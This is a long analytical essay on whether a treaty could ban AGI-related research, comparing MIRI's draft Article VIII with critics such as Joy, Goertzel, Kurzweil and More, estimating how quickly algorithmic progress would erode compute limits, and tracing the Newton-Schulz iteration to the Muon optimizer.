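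On any ordinary reading, the ban allows small gains, and small gains add up. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that cuts the computing needed for training by a tenth. Nobody would call that dramatic. But if ten others do the same and the savings multiply, the eleven methods together reduce the computing to less than a third of the original amount. Tern's engineers might go to prison for achieving almost the same reduction in one paper. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because steady progress is one of the dangers the ban is meant to stop.

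The list of approved techniques closes part of the gap. A company training a model above 10²² FLOP could not use any of the eleven methods until the treaty body approved it. But a secret project would ignore the list, and could learn the methods from the eleven papers.

The word "would" is also a problem, because someone has to predict whether a method will dramatically reduce the cost of a large model when its inventor has not tried it at that scale. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly in large ones. A researcher could therefore break the law with a method that later proves useless, or publish one that seems modest but turns out to be powerful.

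In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues describe a wider ban than the article contains. They write that the prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", as well as research that might make AIs more capable, whereas the article restricts only methods that would have a dramatic effect. The notes also include algorithms for inference (running a finished model), but the article's category mentions only training methods. A technique that made an existing model far more capable by having it check its own work would fall outside that category, though an agency might still restrict it as a material advance toward superintelligence.

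Their enforcement plans also assume the wider version. Inspectors would look for novel methods in medium-sized training runs and treat any they found as evidence of restricted research. But a method that saves a tenth of the computing is novel too, and its inventor has done nothing wrong. Scher's later paper, where "restricted" means banned outright, gives an example of a report that an automated code reviewer might send to inspectors. The report classifies the code as restricted because its algorithm is novel, without considering how much computing it saves: "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research".

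The claim that the ban is narrow is much more accurate for other fields than for AI. Chemists, climate scientists and most doctors who use AI would notice little beyond the limits on training. But much of the work of researchers who improve general-purpose models would come under suspicion, as the authors partly concede when they describe Article VIII as prohibiting "several broad categories of research". The current text would allow slow progress. A version strict enough to stop it would have to restrict most attempts to make general-purpose models better or cheaper, which would make it much like the earlier draft.

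### Six projects

Neither draft classifies individual projects, so the verdicts here are based on a cautious reading of the drafts' wording. In the column for the earlier draft, "restricted" means either controlled or banned.

| Project | November 2025 draft | Earlier draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour classifier built with existing methods | free | free |
| Proof about convergence | free | free |
| Rule-based program for railway timetables | free | restricted |
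| Joint training by twelve hospitals | probably controlled | restricted |
| Training method that saves two-thirds of the computing | prohibited | restricted |
| Attention method that saves 15 percent | unclear | restricted |

A radiologist trains a standard image-recognition network on 40,000 scans to spot tumours. She uses far less than 10²² FLOP and does not improve any training method, so neither draft requires her to get permission. If she redesigned the network to learn from fewer scans, the earlier draft might restrict her work, because its definition of frontier methods includes network designs and it has no medical exemption. The November draft would not restrict it unless her design also worked well for general-purpose models.

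The bridge mathematician's proof is about convergence, or how quickly a search procedure settles on an answer. Tern's engineers, not the mathematician, later improve a method for training AI, and Article VIII applies to their step. Someone who took the notes literally could argue that her proof "might" make training cheaper, but the article itself gives little support for that.

Suppose a student writes a program that plans railway timetables using only logical rules he wrote himself. The earlier draft would restrict this harmless research because symbolic reasoning is an AI paradigm beyond machine learning. The November draft would treat the program as an ordinary specific application.

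The twelve hospitals want to train a shared diagnostic model without moving patient records between them. Each trains a copy on its own computers and sends the others only the changes to the weights. The purpose is medical, but the method is a form of decentralized training. If it works only for small models that read scans, it could not help anyone build a superintelligence outside a monitored facility, and the hospitals should be free to use it. If it could also link scattered chips to train a large language model, an agency would have good reason to restrict it. The controlled tier seems best, because the hospitals could continue while reviewers checked how far the method could scale.

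Tern's method is the easiest to classify as prohibited. It applies to general-purpose models, and its threefold saving equals about a year of progress at the historical rate. The division could still place it in the controlled tier, because Article VIII has no criteria for choosing between the two, but it is hard to see what research would be prohibited if this were not.

The last project concerns attention, the operation by which a language model compares each word in a text with the others. A graduate student finds that the model can skip most of these comparisons without losing accuracy. In her tests on small models, this saves 15 percent of the training computing, a useful but modest gain. But the computing needed for attention rises steeply with the length of the text, so a model that processes whole books might save half. To find out, she may need a training run above 10²² FLOP, and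 she could not get approval for one because her method is not on the list of permitted techniques. She could ask the Research Controls division, which has to answer researchers' questions about the boundary, but she would have to describe the method to get a useful answer. A careful supervisor would probably tell her not to publish until the division replied.

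## The argument that AGI research cannot be separated from computing science

The graduate student with the attention method works on language models, so a regulator would at least know to look at her. Some critics of research bans think the advances that matter most may come from people whom no regulator would watch, such as the bridge mathematician. Their argument has four steps:

1. People could reach AGI from several directions: by improving today's language models, by hand-coding rules of reasoning, by copying the brain, or by some approach that nobody has tried yet.
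2. All of these approaches draw on general fields such as optimization, statistics, mathematics and software engineering, so an advance in a general field may help any of them.
3. When a researcher makes an advance, no test can tell whether it will matter for AGI.
4. A ban that leaves the general fields open therefore leaves a way to AGI open.

People who accept all four steps draw opposite conclusions. Some think an effective ban must cover the general fields. Others reject the ban because they think that no government could police those fields, or that none has the right to.

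### The case for a very broad ban

Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, came close to the broad conclusion in a much-debated essay for Wired (2000). He worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, and thought the computing power for a robot as intelligent as a person might exist by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

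Joy wanted to restrict knowledge itself because it is hard to contain. Making an atomic bomb requires mining and refining uranium, but anyone can copy an idea, and it can't be withdrawn once it has spread. Joy also doubted that the last step towards a dangerous technology would always be as large and difficult as it was for the first atomic bomb. If that step can be small and sudden, a law that applies only at that point may come too late.

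Joy regarded open access to knowledge as a fundamental value, but thought people should re-examine even that if it put everyone in clear danger of extinction. Someone who shares his fear can tolerate a prohibition that is much too broad, because wrongly stopping a thousand harmless projects would be far less bad than missing one that could lead to extinction. This reasoning needs a credible estimate of the danger, though, because people who applied it to every remote chance of disaster would have to give up most of science.

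Joy thought that nuclear technology had been fairly easy to divide into commercial and military uses, and that inspectors could detect tests and measure radioactivity. The newer technologies do not divide so clearly. Checking them would take something like the inspections for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, and with some loss of privacy. Joy also wrote that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. This gives a broad ban one practical advantage. If all research on training methods is illegal, an inspector who finds some doesn't need to work out how much computing it saves.

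Joy never drew the boundary. He hoped that humanity would first agree on where it was heading and then work out what to give up. A legislator has to choose the wording from the start, and Senator Josh Hawley's S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, shows how much broad wording can cover. The bill targets cooperation with China, not AGI development, but it also has to define AI research.

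The bill's definition of artificial intelligence includes systems derived from "machine learning, statistics, or other data processing" techniques that approximate a cognitive task. A final clause adds any other software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions or collect data. That would cover a spreadsheet that helps a school set its timetable. The bill would forbid Americans to do research on artificial intelligence in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or to send information about such research to China.

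If the bridge mathematician wrote her proof with a colleague at a university in Shanghai, she could face a fine of up to $1 million and lose her federal grants, and her university could face a fine of up to $100 million. A program that searches for a good bridge design is artificial intelligence under the bill because it uses computation to aid decisions, and a proof about how fast the search settles is arguably research on it. The trade provisions are even broader and would ban imports of Chinese technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Intellectual property includes any copyrighted work, so the ban, read literally, covers a Chinese statistics textbook.

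A court might well read the text more narrowly, and the research offence applies only to people who act intentionally. The bill also lets the mathematician work with American colleagues, but a ban on AGI that borrowed these definitions would not have that exception and would amount to a licensing system for most of science.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, said in late 2024 that government officials had told him the government once classified areas of physics and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He told the story as a warning. It is one person's account of a private conversation, so it is weak evidence that anyone planned such a policy.

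American law would make the policy difficult but perhaps not impossible. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine the classification of AI research as one of two test cases. They think the First Amendment may give algorithms some protection without ruling out regulation. An agency would also need legal authority for its actions, and its decisions would have to survive review under administrative law. Even classifying a training method inside one company is hard to defend. It would be much harder to defend classifying a branch of mathematics that universities around the world already teach, and doing so would keep little secret.

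### The case that a ban is unworkable or wrong

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt reached the opposite conclusion while working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In their 2012 paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, they asked whether governments could ban AGI research before or after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, meaning an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI is a realistic prospect in the short to medium term.

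Before that moment, they argued, a ban would have to restrict narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, because such systems contain steps towards AGI. No government would force search engines back to the standard of 1997, and it could not easily stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing an approved statistical formula with a better machine-learning program. Officials would also need a rule for telling harmless narrow AI from "proto-AGI", and Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could write one clear enough for policy. They believed the difference was real, but a workshop of a dozen AGI experts, which met largely to devise tests for it, had reached no definite conclusion, and parts of OpenCog also worked as narrow AI.

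After the Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be too obvious for every country to give it up. Some countries might ban it, but others would push ahead while diplomats were still negotiating, and a country that cheated would be harder to catch than one that tested nuclear weapons. Goertzel and Pitt warned that a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would slow AGI somewhat but also shift the work from cooperative countries to rogue ones, which might care less about making it safe. As an exception, they allowed that governments might have time to build a treaty system like the one for nuclear weapons if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment.

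Events have partly supported them. Astra's release may have been such a moment, and the United States and China have still not agreed to a ban. Their claim that monitoring would be next to impossible looks weaker than it did in 2012, because inspectors can count the chips that the largest training runs need. A limit on computing also avoids the question the workshop could not settle, because no official would have to decide whether the hedge fund programmer's program was narrow AI or proto-AGI. He could use any method as long as his training runs stayed small.

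John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that the main obstacle to restricting AI research was military, because computing is so central to modern weapons that restrictions would empower "the worst nations on earth". He also thought a government would find it very hard to stop individuals in its own country from doing such research. He wanted the United States to fund civilian work on "friendly" AI that would not endanger people. He expected AI to help governments assess the dangers of other fast-moving technologies, so a ban would also deprive them of that help.

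The military argument would be just as strong if AGI research could be clearly separated from other computing research, because a rival could still pursue it. It is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, as Scher and colleagues accept, but it is weaker against a treaty that also binds the rivals, if each can check on the other. McGinnis's point about individuals is closer to the argument about general fields, since a person with a good idea and a few chips is the hardest for any inspector to catch.

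Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, thought relinquishment was wrong as well as impractical. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he placed Joy in a centuries-old line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" because six billion people would never agree to give up these technologies, especially those who badly needed the medical and material benefits. If governments enforced relinquishment, he argued, the result would be a "frightening dystopia".

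More's dilemma is a good objection to banning whole fields, because enforcing a ban on new statistics research would mean monitoring universities, private laptops and probably conversations. The objection is much less convincing against a limit on large training runs, which needs far less monitoring.

### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) described their disagreement as one about "granularity", or how finely a society should choose what to give up. He thought society could not abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, because the field resulted from a trend towards smaller parts across all of technology. Many separate projects with different goals were pursuing it. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

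Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, to argue that technology's benefits and risks are deeply entangled. Kaczynski had argued that nobody could keep modern medicine and discard the rest of technology, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Kurzweil agreed, but he thought the benefits outweighed the risks, so he wanted to keep the system that Kaczynski wanted to destroy.

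Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed ethical guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own copying instructions. A permitted device would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, so its operators could stop it from multiplying by cutting off its access. He also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, so people would lose some privacy even under fine-grained relinquishment.

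The restrictions in these examples apply to a feature of a product, not to the science. A chemist may study any aspect of molecular machines but may not build one that copies itself in the wild. The AI equivalent would be a ban on systems that can copy themselves to other computers without help, which is one of the precursors Hernandez proposed. Kurzweil therefore shows that someone can accept that the fields are entangled and still support a narrow ban.

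The comparison with nanotechnology has limits. Nobody can tell from a language model's design whether it will be able to automate AI research, whereas an engineer can read a nanotechnology design and see whether the device carries its own copying instructions.

### Vagueness, dependence and unpredictability

The argument that AGI research cannot be separated from computing science combines three claims: the border between the two is vague, the fields depend on each other, and nobody can predict which results will matter. Each claim needs different evidence, and a legislature would have to answer each one differently.

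Goertzel and Pitt argue mainly that the border around AGI research is vague. They ask at exactly what level of intelligence a government would ban a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot, and there is no good answer. But a vague border can have many clear cases on either side. No exact minute separates day from night, yet a law that requires headlights after dark works well enough if it names a time, such as half an hour after sunset. A research law could likewise set a figure, for example by restricting any method that cuts the computing needed for a general-purpose model by more than half. The figure would be arbitrary, and some people would aim just below it, but Tern's engineers would know whether the law restricted their work.

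Kurzweil's point is that AGI research depends on general fields. A ban on those fields would harm medicine and engineering, which use the same mathematics, but this dependence does not show that the ban is necessary. Burglars' crowbars depend on metallurgy, yet police can act against burglary without restricting metallurgy. Similarly, a government could leave the mathematician alone and still forbid Tern's training method or its large training run. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs a further premise, that nobody can control the later steps in development either. That premise is more plausible when general results feed directly into AI, because regulators have fewer chances to act if an engineer can use a theorem the same afternoon than if it needs years of adaptation.

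Unpredictability is harder to deal with. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, replied to Joy that nobody can judge in advance which technologies to give up. He and his colleagues had built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. The American military's research agency had developed the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share expensive machines. Both projects succeeded because they let people share information instead. Artificial intelligence has similar examples, such as the transformer, which came out of work on machine translation.

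But unpredictability can also be an argument for restricting research. Dertouzos also wrote that researchers could see no critical technologies on the horizon that would lead to intelligent machines, and he advised waiting until there was more than imagination behind the danger. Yet neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, were already decades old. If experts cannot tell dangerous research from safe research, someone as worried as Joy would take that as a reason to restrict more of it.

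His examples also show only that people often fail to foresee what a technology will be used for, which is less than he claimed. A regulator has the easier task of predicting which projects are more likely than others to make general-purpose models cheaper. A team trying to make them cheaper is far more likely to do so than a mathematician thinking about bridges. The regulator will still miss some important work, and the damage depends on how much it misses.

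Suppose the computing needed for a given level of skill keeps falling at the historical rate of a factor of three a year. Five years of unrestricted research would reduce it by a factor of 243. If a ban stopped only the clear cases, and these accounted for four-fifths of the progress, five years would bring only as much improvement as one year did before, a factor of three. The four-fifths share is invented, but the example shows that a ban with a large gap could still make a limit on training last five times as long. Step 4 is true in this example, since a way to AGI remains open, but after five years research would be four years behind where it would have been without the ban.

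The result depends on progress arriving in many small pieces. If most progress comes from rare, large discoveries, an average of four-fifths means little. A single unexpected discovery in statistics could cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred, and no list of clear cases would have included it. A limit on training runs would still help after such a discovery only if the new method needed enough chips for inspectors to find them.

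## How fast free research would weaken a limit on computing power

A limit on training runs doesn't require a ban on research if the limit can hold while scientists keep publishing. How long it holds depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and on whether the people improving them need enough chips for inspectors to notice. The rate of improvement in MIRI's draft, a factor of three a year, matches the estimate from a study of language models built between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60 a year, and at the upper end the limit would restrict little within two years.

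### Estimating the rate

New models usually combine better algorithms with better data and more computing, so researchers have to separate the contributions statistically. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how badly a model will do at guessing the next word of a text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and the other letters are constants. The team assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more weights and more training text than it does, and that this advantage grows by a fixed percentage each year. They fitted the equation to hundreds of past models and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given error halved about every eight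 months. That is nearly a threefold fall each year and a 22,000-fold fall over the whole period.

Anson Ho, the study's lead author, works at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and has since sharply criticized the study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he puts the 95 percent confidence interval at 1.5 to 64 times a year. He also concedes that the study treated every company as equally good at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make growth as much as nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

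A later method uses test scores instead of prediction error. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They assumed that capability, C, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computing, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. At the estimated values, a k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 in a year, the computing needed for a fixed capability falls that year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

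That result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of four a year, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of twenty. The range across all three families is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no progress, which the data barely rule out.

Prices offer a separate check on the rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given test score with leading models fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

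In his Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess for the rate of progress has risen to ten times a year, counting every stage of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6 times a year for models of fixed size trained on fixed data. The figures differ partly because Ho counts better training data as progress and Gundlach does not. A treaty body would care about both better data and better algorithms, since a developer can use either just as easily to get under a limit on computing power.

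### Why catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress describe how quickly the computing power needed to reproduce an ability falls once some model has it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes this catch-up progress from frontier progress, in which better algorithms produce abilities that no model had before.

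He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten tests. At each level of ability, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least computing power used to train them. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how reliable he judged each level to be fell 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. These figures measure past progress. His forecast for the next year was lower than the headline 60-fold, at about 20-fold with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

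The individual lines range from a twofold fall a year at one level to a nearly 30,000-fold fall at another. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of computing. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and a week of research is unlikely to explain the difference. A critic commenting on the post took the spread as proof that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models may be better tuned to the tests. But the critic's own forecast was close to Scher's. Scher expected that by September 2026 a developer could match one DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its training computing, and the critic expected about a thirteenth.

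Followers have several advantages. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed 3 percent of the computing. Followers also know that the goal is reachable. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several companies matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, some with several times less computing.

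A ban would remove part of this advantage, because nobody could lawfully build new large models for others to copy. Existing models would remain, and MIRI's draft lets companies keep running them. The catch-up rate is therefore suitable for estimating how soon a small group could reproduce something like Astra. The slower frontier rate is a better guide for an AGI or superintelligence that nobody has built.

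### How long MIRI's thresholds would last

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the limit in MIRI's draft. The monitored range starts at 10²² FLOP, so the training run would fall below it once the computing needed had dropped by a factor of 100. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year, that takes log 100 ÷ log r years.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
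|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, test scores | 6 | 2.6 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 2.0 |
| Scher, median for catch-up | 16 | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average for catch-up | 60 | 1.1 |

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, but at every rate in the table the limit would hold for less than one decade. Once the ability requires less than 10²² FLOP, very small groups could develop it. The sixteen H100 chips that the draft allows outside a monitored site cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations.

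The table's assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Its starting point is a guess, because nobody knows how much computing an AGI needs. If it needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, every figure doubles, to 8.4 years at a factor of three and 3.3 years at a factor of sixteen. The table also keeps the thresholds fixed, although the treaty body could lower them. Some of the measured savings in training come from letting a model reason for longer each time someone uses it, so a group with sixteen chips might train a capable model but be able to run it only slowly.

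The most doubtful assumption is that research would continue at its old pace under the limit. Engineers need computing power to test their ideas, so a treaty that restricts it might slow their work even if it had no rules about research.

### What earlier inventions required

Barnett (2025) tested this against the historical record in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used in the main training stage of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the computing used to train every model in the paper's experiments, and noted the hardware.

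Many of these inventions took very little computing power. The team behind the transformer used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its published experiments. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and the inventors only had to check that it ran faster. Scher's figure that about half the methods needed fewer than eight H100 chips comes from this paper. A cap on total computing at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Barnett concluded that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

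MIRI's limits are looser than either of those levels. According to Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 innovations each took less than 10²² FLOP across all their experiments, and none took as much as 10²⁴. The draft's limit of sixteen chips would have been more of an obstacle, but mainly to research on spreading the training of one model across many chips. The table lists the hardware used for 23 of the innovations. About seven used more than sixteen chips, and all of those were methods for this kind of training.

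Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, and his result supports the case for restricting research. He acknowledges its weaknesses. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and they often leave out later checks that a method still helps in a large model. His list also omits anything that companies keep secret, as well as post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished model to follow instructions or to reason. The inventions therefore probably took more computing power than his figures show. On the other hand, the inventors had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner, and look for methods that suit small models.

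The amount of computing used to develop an invention has also been rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year for inventions that needed real training. If that continued, a typical invention of this kind would take around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and MIRI's limits would then start to hold back research. It is hard to know whether this will happen. Researchers may be using more computing because the remaining ideas require it, or only because their employers have bought more chips.

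His list also suggests that a research ban would have to cover academics as well as companies. Companies produced 29 of the innovations and academics produced seven, including AdamW, a rule for adjusting weights that both models use.

### Improvements that grow with scale

An invention that costs little to develop may still need a large training run before it is worth much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. They removed a small transformer's modern components one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than half the computing. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, made the small model only 7.9 times more efficient than its predecessor,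 not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Because savings overlap, a string of modest methods may weaken a limit less than their separate gains suggest.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. To look for the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Ho's Epoch AI article. They extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the size of a notable training run in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage.

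This helps explain why published figures for the transformer's saving differ so much. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of 7.2, while Gundlach and colleagues report that the 2024 study gives a factor of 60. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the saving depends on the size at which it is measured.

They identified one other change that depends on size. Developers used to follow a rule that made models grow much faster than their training text, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the two should grow together. The new rule, called Chinchilla scaling, cut the computing power needed by a further factor of 3.7 at the model sizes of 2023. All the other changes the team counted gave a combined factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400, and on a logarithmic scale the two changes that depend on size account for 88 percent of the total.

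So part of the apparently steady stream of discoveries may be the growth of training runs, which lets developers get more out of a few old discoveries. In one of the team's examples, a series of ever larger modern models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but does not improve compared with ordinary transformers. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would stop this kind of progress without forbidding anyone to publish. Gundlach and colleagues mention regulation among the limits on computing that might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

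Their result also makes the table of years less reliable, because the table assumes that a method saves the same proportion of computing at every size of run. The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold when the computing grew thirtyfold. If a future method followed the same pattern and cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would cut it by a factor of only about 15 in a run of 10²² FLOP. The computing needed would then fall more slowly as it approached the unmonitored range.

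But the evidence for this is thin. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure comes from extending a line across five orders of magnitude. The team notes that the multiples depend heavily on the slope of the LSTM line, and that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results. They ran no experiments on training data and covered innovations only up to 2023, before reasoning models arrived.

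### Whether researchers could manage with fewer chips

Barnett and Gundlach can both be right, since the transformer took little computing power to invent but was most valuable in large runs. They differ over how well a limit on computing power would restrict research. Inspectors who control large runs also control much of the research if engineers can recognise a good method only by trying it in a large model, but very little of it if small experiments are enough.

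Many methods that do well in small tests disappoint in large ones, as Scher reported, and the reverse also happens. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method published in 2019. It looked unimpressive in the small models of the time, where memory was not a problem, but became crucial as models grew. Under a cap, a secret team with sixteen chips might have discarded it. Companies behave as if experiments matter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on computing for research and development.

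However, spending on computing power does not prove that research needs it, and the Gundlach study suggests that researchers may need less. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with runs smaller than 10¹⁸ FLOP, by comparing how quickly two designs improved as they grew. A clandestine team could test a new method the same way. It would risk being wrong about how the method behaves in large models, but it would know which ideas deserved a larger test. Scher wrote in 2026 that how much computing holds back frontier research is "not publicly established", and the companies that could answer the question have commercial reasons not to disclose what they know.

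This disagreement affects how far a ban must reach. If large tests are essential, a treaty body could leave publication free and focus on experiments between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft already requires approval. It could refuse to approve runs that test new training methods, and lower the monitored threshold as methods improved. Researchers could then seldom find out which of their ideas worked. If small tests are enough, that policy would delay the problem by a few years at best, and only a rule restricting the research itself, such as Article VIII, could do more. On balance, the evidence suggests that a cap would slow research noticeably, but not enough to sustain a halt for decades.

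Training data complicates the choice. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the recent gains, partly because models kept improving during a year when training runs grew little. In experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gain from updating a model's design and training method, from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, with the gain from replacing a 2019 collection of web pages with a carefully filtered one from 2025. Updating the data produced the larger gain, though they warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant.

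If that holds for the largest models too, a research ban limited to network designs and training procedures would miss the main source of progress. Scher's list of ways to verify a ban includes checking training data for prohibited improvements. But search engine companies also routinely filter web pages, and a rule limiting how well they can do it would be much harder to write than a rule against a new kind of network.

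## Mathematics, statistics and optimization

A mathematician who studies matrices, unlike a company that filters web pages for a language model, may not know that her work touches AI, even if her result later halves the cost of training such a model. One result of this kind first appeared in a German journal in 1933, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used it in 2025 to train a language model with a trillion weights. A ban could have applied at several points between the two, and its effect on mathematics would have been very different at each.

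### What each field supplies

Optimization is the study of how to choose values that make a quantity as small or as large as possible. An airline uses it to assign crews to flights at the lowest cost. In machine learning, the quantity is the model's error on its training examples, and the values are its weights. A program calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Language models have so many weights and train on so much text that developers estimate these changes in error from a small random batch of text at each step. The approach goes back to a 1951 paper by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro on solving equations with noisy measurements.

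The measure of error used to train language models comes from statistics. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training penalises it for giving the correct word a low probability. This is an application of maximum likelihood, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed about a century ago. Researchers also use statistics to fit scaling laws and to check whether a better test score could be due to chance.

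The rest of mathematics supplies most of the techniques used in AI development. A language model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and most of its computation is matrix multiplication. Linear algebra is the study of matrices, and numerical linear algebra is the study of how computers can work with them quickly and without large rounding errors.

### From the Newton-Schulz iteration to Muon

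In 1933 Günther Schulz published a way to invert a matrix by starting with a rough guess and improving it through repeated multiplication. Mathematicians call it the Newton-Schulz iteration because it applies Newton's method for solving equations to matrices. *The Polar Express* (2025) traces a related version, which orthogonalizes a matrix, to several papers, the first from 1970.

A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions. Suppose one stretches by 0.9 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. Orthogonalizing it keeps the directions but sets every stretch to 1. A computer could find each direction separately, which is slow. The Newton-Schulz iteration multiplies the whole matrix by itself in a way that changes every stretch x at once:

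x → 1.5x − 0.5x³

The stretch of 0.9 becomes 0.986 after one round and 0.9997 after two. The stretch of 0.1 needs eight rounds to reach 0.998. Each round uses only matrix multiplication and addition, which AI chips do very quickly.

Keller Jordan and several collaborators used this in October 2024, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Most developers then used AdamW, a rule that adjusts each weight separately. Jordan's rule, Muon, adjusts a whole matrix of weights together. It keeps a running average of recent adjustments and orthogonalizes that average before each step. Its inventors had noticed that a few directions usually dominate the adjustments, and they guessed that the neglected directions also contain things a model needs to learn.

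They also changed the iteration itself:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

With these numbers, a stretch of 0.1 reaches 0.99 in two rounds instead of eight, but then drops to 0.71, rises to 1.11, and never settles at 1. This would be useless where an accurate answer is needed, but the inventors found that training tolerates errors of about 30 percent. Five rounds are enough and add less than 1 percent to the arithmetic of a typical training run.

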